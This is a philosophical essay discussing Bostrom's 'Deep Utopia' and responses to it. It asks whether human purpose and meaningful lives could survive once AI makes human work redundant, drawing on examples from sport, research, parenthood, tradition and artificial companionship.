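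The precedent usually cited for reassurance is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, finds a message of hope in what has happened to chess since. Cheadle writes in *Why Does Anyone Do Anything?* that he was ten that year and went on to memorize openings, travel to tournaments and win some of them, although human players were, by his account, already essentially obsolete. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly finds that sport has not suffered much from superhuman machines, and takes this as some evidence that competition between humans may be enough for meaning.

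These cases show that people will play a game even when machines play it better. Alexander, however, is worried about contests between humans whose result everyone could know beforehand. The cases don't address that worry, because the top chess players since Kasparov still don't know which of them will win when they play each other.

A better reply uses Nguyen's distinction. A slow runner in a city marathon already knows that she won't win and can guess her time to within a few minutes, but she runs anyway. Perfect prediction would damage spectator sport and achievement play far more than it would damage her run. She might lose the hope of surprising herself, a real loss, though she could choose not to look at the forecast. Organizers could issue everyone the same model of body, as some sailing classes do with boats. Alexander himself imagines a place where people lift weights in randomly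 assigned biological bodies and nobody understands genetics. Such rules would need policing, and the rich would try to get round them. Alexander is therefore probably right to predict endless arguments about fairness, but athletes already have those arguments and still compete.

### Research and art as pastimes

Unlike running a marathon, doing research may be worse if it has no use. Gary David O'Brien's *All Play and No Work?* (2025) discusses work that people value for itself and find meaning in, such as science, philosophy and making art. He argues that automating this work poses a different threat from automating chores, and one that is harder to solve. When a machine takes over the dishwashing, people lose nothing they wanted, since they only wanted clean dishes. But people also value doing philosophy, and O'Brien argues that doing it may become pointless if an AI does it more efficiently.

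He expects the damage to come in two ways. AI could weaken the incentives to do such work, which might lead to a great deskilling of humanity. And even if people carried on, the mere existence of the AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of what they did. A society with unlimited wealth could address the incentive problem by paying people to study whatever they like, but that wouldn't solve the second problem. A scientist who spends ten years on a question that a machine could answer in a few hours may learn a great deal, but nobody else needs her to find the answer.

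Harvey Lederman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. He considers Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved thousands or perhaps millions of lives. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he relieved the suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about. This would reassure a researcher whose result a distant alien had found first, but not one whose drug an AI had already delivered to patients.

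One answer is that research could continue as a game. Huang and Ryall, in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, argue that most philosophy is already a form of game-playing, so philosophers would have little to adjust to. O'Brien rejects the retreat to a utopia of games that he finds in Suits and Danaher. An argument in Tasioulas's (2024) essay on work and play in the shadow of AI would support O'Brien. Tasioulas holds that the core intrinsic value of work is achievement, which means using human powers to meet difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end". On this view, a game can be as difficult as anyone likes and still fall short because its goal, such as putting a ball in a hole, is not very worthwhile.

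Research played as a game is better than golf by this standard, because understanding is worth having even when somebody else had it first. A student who proves a known theorem without looking it up has done something worthwhile, but it is still an exercise, and a mathematician used to extending human knowledge would feel the difference. *Deep Utopia* offers that mathematician a good deal, but not a way to continue that work.

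O'Brien proposes slowing AI down. He claims only a prima facie reason to do so, which stronger reasons could outweigh, and cures for diseases are an obvious candidate. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, doubt that holding back the technology would work. They argue that if society merely refused to deploy machines that could replace people, workers would realize they were useful only because of the policy, and their self-esteem would suffer. A more thorough halt seems unfeasible to them, and too demanding given the expected benefits. They recommend a life of play, or a life of excellence in collaboration with machines. A slowdown is also an odd answer to Bostrom's question of how to live in a solved world, since it only postpones that world.

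It might still help people who live through the transition, though. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that meaningful activities grow out of a particular history, so some losses cannot be made up for even when plenty of other sources of meaning exist. A fifty-year-old mathematician can't simply replace mathematics with sailing, whereas someone who grew up in utopia would have no such career to miss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that AI may inspire ambitious people to new heights of science and art. That seems plausible while people and machines still need each other, but much less so at technological maturity.

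### Danger on request

The simplest complaint about games is that nothing important depends on their outcome. Bostrom raised it himself on Clearer Thinking, where he called artificial purposes "fake purposes in some sense" because nobody needs to defeat the monster at the end of a video game.

Higher stakes do not always improve a game. Nguyen discusses an example by Adrian Currie in which friends at a party are playing a silly game called Bag On Your Head, until a rich guest offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner. Everyone turns serious and the game stops being fun. But this argument works only for light-hearted games. Someone who climbs Everest may want real danger, and in a solved world a rescuer could always catch her if she fell.

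Alexander's favorite idea in Bostrom's book is zones without rescue, which appear only in a few almost throwaway references. In such a zone, there are no machines to save a climber, and if she dies, she stays dead. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and screams that she regrets her choice and wants to come home. He suggests agreeing on a safe word in advance, and wonders whether the law should also allow zones without one.

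If the climber can call for rescue with a safe word, she can still die, but only if the fall kills her at once, knocks her out or leaves her too proud to speak. That may be enough danger for most people. Without a safe word, somebody has to listen to her beg for her life and do nothing because she signed a form before the climb. She was calm when she made that decision, but she now knows what dying in a crevasse is like, which she didn't know then. It is hard to see why her earlier decision should override her plea when a rescue would take away only the meaning of a climb.

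The zones are also somewhat artificial. Climbers on Everest today may die because nobody can reach them, while in utopia they would die because somebody had decided not to rescue them. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar problem with protected jobs, where people know that the need for them has been arranged. Danger also doesn't make the goal any more necessary, since it gives the climber a pressing reason not to fall but no need to be on the mountain.

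Alexander's other suggestion works better here. He imagines a utopian version of the Amish, who shun much modern technology, where a bored visitor could do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn didn't grow. She would freely choose to move to the farm, but once there she would need the corn, so hoeing would no longer be a game. He also imagines someone forgetting utopia and living for a century as Napoleon in a simulation. The stakes would feel entirely real, but the person would be wrong about nearly everything, which was one of the main problems with Nozick's machine.

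Someone would also have to decide whether zones without a safe word should be legal. Alexander mentions politics as a plausible source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses, since disputes like this one would remain however rich everyone became. The dispute would exist because people disagree about what they owe a stranger in a crevasse, not because they needed a way to pass the time.

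## Purposes that come from other people, and whether they give life meaning

Bostrom looks for purposes that people don't invent just to have something to do. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he called them "realer or more natural" than the goals of golf. He expects most of the ones that remain in a solved world to come from sociocultural entanglement, the ties to people and traditions that make up his fifth ring.

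### A wish that only one person can fulfill

Bostrom's simplest case has two people in it, A and B:

1. A wants B to have what B wants.
2. B wants A to do a certain thing personally.
3. A can therefore give B what B wants only by doing that thing.

If one person wants another to do something, a machine could do it faster and better, but then the other person wouldn't have done it. For example, if a father wants his daughter to cook him dinner on Sundays and she sends a robot, he gets a better dinner but not what he wanted, because she didn't cook it.

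Golf also rules out machines, but a golfer accepts that rule for her own sake and can drop it when she gets tired of it. The daughter can't change her father's wish just by deciding to. In a plastic world, she could edit herself to stop caring about his wish, and he could edit himself to stop having it, so the purpose lasts only while both of them leave that part of their minds alone. They have some reason to leave it alone, because if she suggested that he adjust himself until a robot's cooking pleased him just as much, she would be asking him to care a little less about her.

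The Independent gives the example of a handmade gift that expresses a feeling for another person. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, suggested a wedding speech. An AI might write a very good one, but the couple asked for their friend's own thoughts, and a friend who put no effort into it would not have met the obligation. Bostrom agreed that such cases are very common, and said that the aesthetic significance of a thing often depends on who made it, why and how. The friend could pass off the AI's speech as his own, and the couple might be just as moved, but they would be deceived, like Nozick's happy man whose family only pretends to love him.

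Alexander finds the two-person case "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person gives another a purpose by pledging to be sad unless the other climbs Everest, and she rewires her brain if she can't keep the pledge unaided. Bostrom invites this parody when he suggests that people could give a friend a purpose by adopting a suitable wish. He concedes that the bare case is "a bit hokey perhaps" but replies that subtler versions are common. Alexander himself gives the example of a World Cup player, whose community already cares how the team does.

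The reader James, in his notes on Goodreads, describes a similar stunt in which a friend arranges to fall into a pool of lava unless you prove a theorem without AI. He lists it under artificial purpose, which seems right. You would have a real and urgent reason to prove the theorem, but your friend created the danger to keep you busy. The father, by contrast, would want his daughter's cooking even if she had plenty of other things to do. A wish that would disappear as soon as the other person had enough to do offers only an indirect form of artificial purpose. James also explains the ordinary cases well. He writes that people want love and friendship from others, and that these wants come with built-in rules, many of them about who has to do what. For example, a friend's sympathy has to come from the friend, and nobody has to invent that rule.

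### Raising a child when a robot could do it better

Purpose, as Bostrom defines it, takes sustained effort, so parenthood is a more serious candidate than dinners and speeches, which take a few hours. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the more plausible sources of purpose that survives technological maturity. He imagined a robot that replaces a parent, looks exactly the same and does the job better. Even if nobody noticed, the original parent's relationship with the child would have ended, and he thinks people who care about truth in relationships could count this as a loss.

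In Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis draws from the book the argument that if an AI nanny is better for a child, parents who insist on doing the job themselves always do some harm. That follows only if being raised by one's own parents has no benefit in itself, or too small a benefit to make up the difference. Parents could also divide the work, letting the AI treat fevers and teach algebra while they read the bedtime stories. But the objection does apply to a father who teaches his son algebra badly because he needs something to do.

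Bostrom's reply also covers only relationships that already exist. It explains why a six-year-old's mother shouldn't be replaced, but not why the mother rather than a machine should have started raising her. Chace also points out that parenting could take up only a small part of a very long life, so even a devoted parent would need other purposes. Twenty years of parenting would be 2% of a thousand-year life. Grown children may still want things from their parents, but presumably less often.

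### Traditions and the dead

A tradition can occupy people for much longer than a childhood. Bostrom argues that some traditions continue only if the community's members take part, so the community could not keep them up by building robots to perform the rituals. Alexander's examples are going to church on Easter and fasting on Yom Kippur. For atheists, he suggests honoring ancestors, such as a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

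In one way the grandmother's wish is a firmer source of purpose than the father's. He may decide next week that he prefers the robot's cooking, but she is dead, so she can't change her mind and no one can edit it. But remembering her doesn't make her any happier, so her wish gives her grandchildren a reason to act only if people can owe something to the dead, as many believe when they keep a promise made at a deathbed.

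Alexander doubts that religion would survive in a solved world. Vastly more intelligent people might work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, religious purposes lose their basis. Even if one is, going to church might mean no more than filing a tax return once everybody knows exactly what each act of worship achieves. He also asks how people could pray when they have no unmet needs, or atone when they could remove their sinfulness with neurotechnology.

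Proof that no religion is true would be a serious loss for believers but would do less damage to the fifth ring as a whole. A woman who fasts because her family has fasted for centuries can go on doing so without believing in God, so Bostrom's point about tradition still applies to her. Alexander's comparison with taxes is weaker, because taxpayers seldom love the tax office, whereas a believer who became certain that God exists and is good might go to church more gladly than before. People could still pray to give thanks, and a man who had edited out his cruelty would still have to face the people he had been cruel to. Alexander is more convincing about faith in the sense of trust without proof, which certainty would end. He wonders whether people who missed it could go somewhere that erased the answer from their minds, but their faith would then depend on ignorance they had arranged.

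### Quiet values

Honoring ancestors is also one of Bostrom's examples of quiet values, subtle reasons for action that people now overlook because other needs are more urgent. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but invisible because the sun is so much brighter. The sun stands for pain, injustice, catastrophe and the daily business of getting by. If people ever dealt with all of that, they might notice many fainter reasons, such as keeping up a tradition or giving a beautiful shape to a life or a friendship. Bostrom thinks it would then be appropriate to give these reasons more weight. Lives might become more like artworks, which people would have to make themselves to express what they wanted to.

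The comparison to stars implies that quiet values already matter more than people think, while the comparison to widening pupils implies that people should respond more strongly to values that haven't changed. The difference matters because Bostrom says that quiet values would make up a larger portion of people's reasons, and a larger portion can still be a small amount. Suppose urgent needs supply 95 of every 100 reasons to act and quiet values supply 5. If the urgent needs disappear, all the remaining reasons come from quiet values, but there are still only 5. Quiet values could fill the gap only if people now underestimate them twentyfold, or if it is right to care more about small things when there are no big ones.

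James is sympathetic but objects that "wasted motion is still just wasted motion". He thinks people should become more attentive to things they do value, without lowering their standards for what counts as valuable. People can already try to tell greater attentiveness from lowered standards when they have fewer urgent things to do. For example, a man might retire and begin to visit his parents' grave, which he neglected for thirty years. The visits are only a pastime if he goes just to fill his afternoons. If he comes to think he should have gone all along, he has probably noticed something that mattered even while he was too busy to see it.

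### If people prefer artificial friends

All these purposes depend on somebody wanting something from a particular person. Greenberg mentioned a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who wouldn't choose every one of her other friends over an AI. He wondered whether she would still choose him next year. Bostrom accepted that better artificial companions would remove one of the ways people are useful to each other.

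Most people's first reaction is that spending their time with machines would be bad. Bostrom shares some of this distaste but wants to know whether it reflects more than upbringing, since a generation that grew up with artificial companions might see the objection as an old people's hang-up. Greenberg answered that it matters to him whether a companion is conscious. Bostrom replied that people might stop thinking about the question. He said some philosophers already deny that anyone is conscious and live much as everybody else does. He added that some artificial companions may be conscious, and might be better friends in the same ways that some people are better friends than others.

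Whether digital friends have feelings may matter even if people forget to ask. A man whose wife only pretends to love him may never wonder about it either. Conscious companions might extend the fifth ring, because B in Bostrom's case need not be human. A digital friend with wishes of its own could want a person to write it a poem. But a company that designs a companion to be as agreeable as possible has little reason to make it demanding. People who spent their lives with such companions would have plenty of company, but no friends who would be hurt if they forgot a birthday.

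Existing ties are probably safe from this, because hardly anyone would replace a brother with someone more charming. But later generations might form fewer ties to begin with. Bostrom admits that it is "not completely obvious" how people will choose, so he claims only that the fifth ring could survive in a solved world.

### From purpose to meaning

Someone can have a purpose without having a meaningful life. The daughter has a good reason to cook on Sunday, but few people would call Sunday dinner the meaning of her life. Bostrom uses a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz to examine whether a redundant person's life can have meaning. Chace describes the theory as objectivist, meaning that people can't make their lives meaningful just by deciding that they are. This matters in a plastic world, where anyone could produce the feeling of meaning on demand. According to Chace, Metz looks for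 a life that improves overall and includes originality and help for others.

According to Hammerton, the theory says that a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces value. If machines produce everything better, human effort adds nothing, so lives in utopia don't meet this requirement. Bostrom replies that people could still orient themselves toward the good by loving and appreciating it. They would have more good around them to love than anyone has now, and he asks why that wouldn't be enough.

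The reply has some appeal, since a bedridden old woman who loves her family and delights in what they do doesn't seem to have lost all meaning from her life. But Alexander Fleming, whose penicillin saved so many people, seems to have had something that a person who merely admired his work did not. If admiration were enough, the second ring would already give meaning to anyone who contemplated goodness in the right spirit, and the fifth wouldn't be needed for that.

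Bostrom could also use the fifth ring to answer Metz. If the father wants his daughter's own cooking, then when she cooks, she produces value that no machine can. If sociocultural entanglement works as Bostrom hopes, people are not entirely redundant and can pass this part of Metz's test, though on a domestic scale that will not satisfy anyone who thinks meaning requires a contribution like Fleming's.

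Bostrom goes on to develop his own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". (Chace attributes it to Metz, but Hammerton credits Bostrom with it.) According to the definition that another reader copied out on Goodreads, a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The purpose is encompassing for that person. Chace takes this to mean that it absorbs much of the person's time and energy.
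2. The person has strong reason to embrace it.
3. That reason comes from a context of justification outside the person's mundane existence.

A monk who devotes his life to serving God meets all three conditions if God exists and deserves it. A golfer who thinks of nothing but golf meets the first, but she plays for her own enjoyment, which is part of her everyday life. The daughter has a strong reason to cook, but Sunday dinners are neither encompassing nor very far from the everyday. Many purposes in the fifth ring would therefore not give life meaning by Bostrom's own definition. The best candidates are larger purposes, such as preserving a language or form of worship that a people has handed down for a thousand years, if duties to ancestors and descendants count as outside one's mundane existence.

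Religion matters more here than it did earlier as one tradition among several, because it offers the clearest examples of a reason from beyond everyday life. If people came to know that God exists and wants their devotion, they would have a stronger reason to embrace that purpose. By this definition, their lives would be more meaningful, even if they found religious services dull. Alexander fears that such certainty would have a different effect.

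Hammerton considers the theory worth attention, though not groundbreaking, and he has two complaints. First, Bostrom suggests that utopia's pleasures and rich experiences may make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. This omission matters when people have to choose between a utopian life and one like today's, with less pleasure and perhaps more meaning, though it doesn't undermine the claim that each ring adds something to the ones before it. Bostrom's remark that pleasure might be the most important single thing suggests that he favors pleasure, but it doesn't justify that preference.

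Second, Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals. Hammerton grants that Bostrom could reply that he never meant to write a technical work on value. But whether lives in a solved world can be meaningful depends largely on whether a meaningful life has to produce something good, and Hammerton thinks Bostrom and Metz disagree about exactly that. A plausible theory on which such lives are meaningful makes the hopeful answer possible, but doesn't make it more likely than Metz's.

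### Life after work

Agatonović, who ties meaning to work, objects to Bostrom directly. He points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realization, through which people develop and use their powers. He also sees a risk that a world dominated by autonomous machines would leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas.

How much this objection threatens Bostrom's view depends on what counts as work. If work means paid employment, the objection fails, because children and retired people can live meaningful lives without jobs. If it means using one's powers to make something, a utopian can still build a boat by hand. The objection is most serious if self-realization requires work that somebody needs. Artificial purposes don't meet that requirement, so the fifth ring becomes Bostrom's best defense. A father who wants his daughter's cooking, or a congregation that wants its own members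 to sing, needs work from those particular people.

David Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, takes nearly the opposite view, though he isn't replying to Bostrom's book. His essay is about life after superintelligence averts disaster and solves people's problems. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy its social side but find the work itself tiresome, so they might be happier in a greatly improved version of village life. He expects some meanings to fade and new ones to replace them, as already happens all the time.

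*Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution review of theory and evidence, partly supports Chapman. It finds that the relationship between work and meaning is far less clear than people commonly suppose, and that it varies greatly among today's workers and over time. That counts against any claim that everybody needs a job to have a meaningful life, but it doesn't show that only a minority find meaning in their work. Agatonović could also reply that a tedious job fails to realize a person's powers and so isn't the kind of work he is defending.

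Chapman's village fits the fifth ring well, since it relies on people who want one another's company. But Chapman would reject Bostrom's theory of meaning. He thinks people are mistaken to look for real meaning in some other realm and discount the meanings in everyday life, whereas Bostrom's third condition requires a reason from outside everyday life. For Chapman, Sunday dinner can be as good an example of meaning as the monk's vocation.

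Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, questions the need for purpose. In his review of Bostrom's book, he says it is too concerned with satisfying the values of the culture that now debates utopia and AI. He thinks those values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions, and he expects that his own feelings about having a purpose would change greatly if he lived for millions of years.

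An objectivist can reply that people may stop wanting something that is still good for them. A man who edits away his wish for friends does not make friendship worthless. But it is harder to say what people lose if their culture never taught them to want a purpose, and they love their families, keep their festivals and enjoy their tea. They might also cook for their fathers on Sundays without thinking of it as a purpose.
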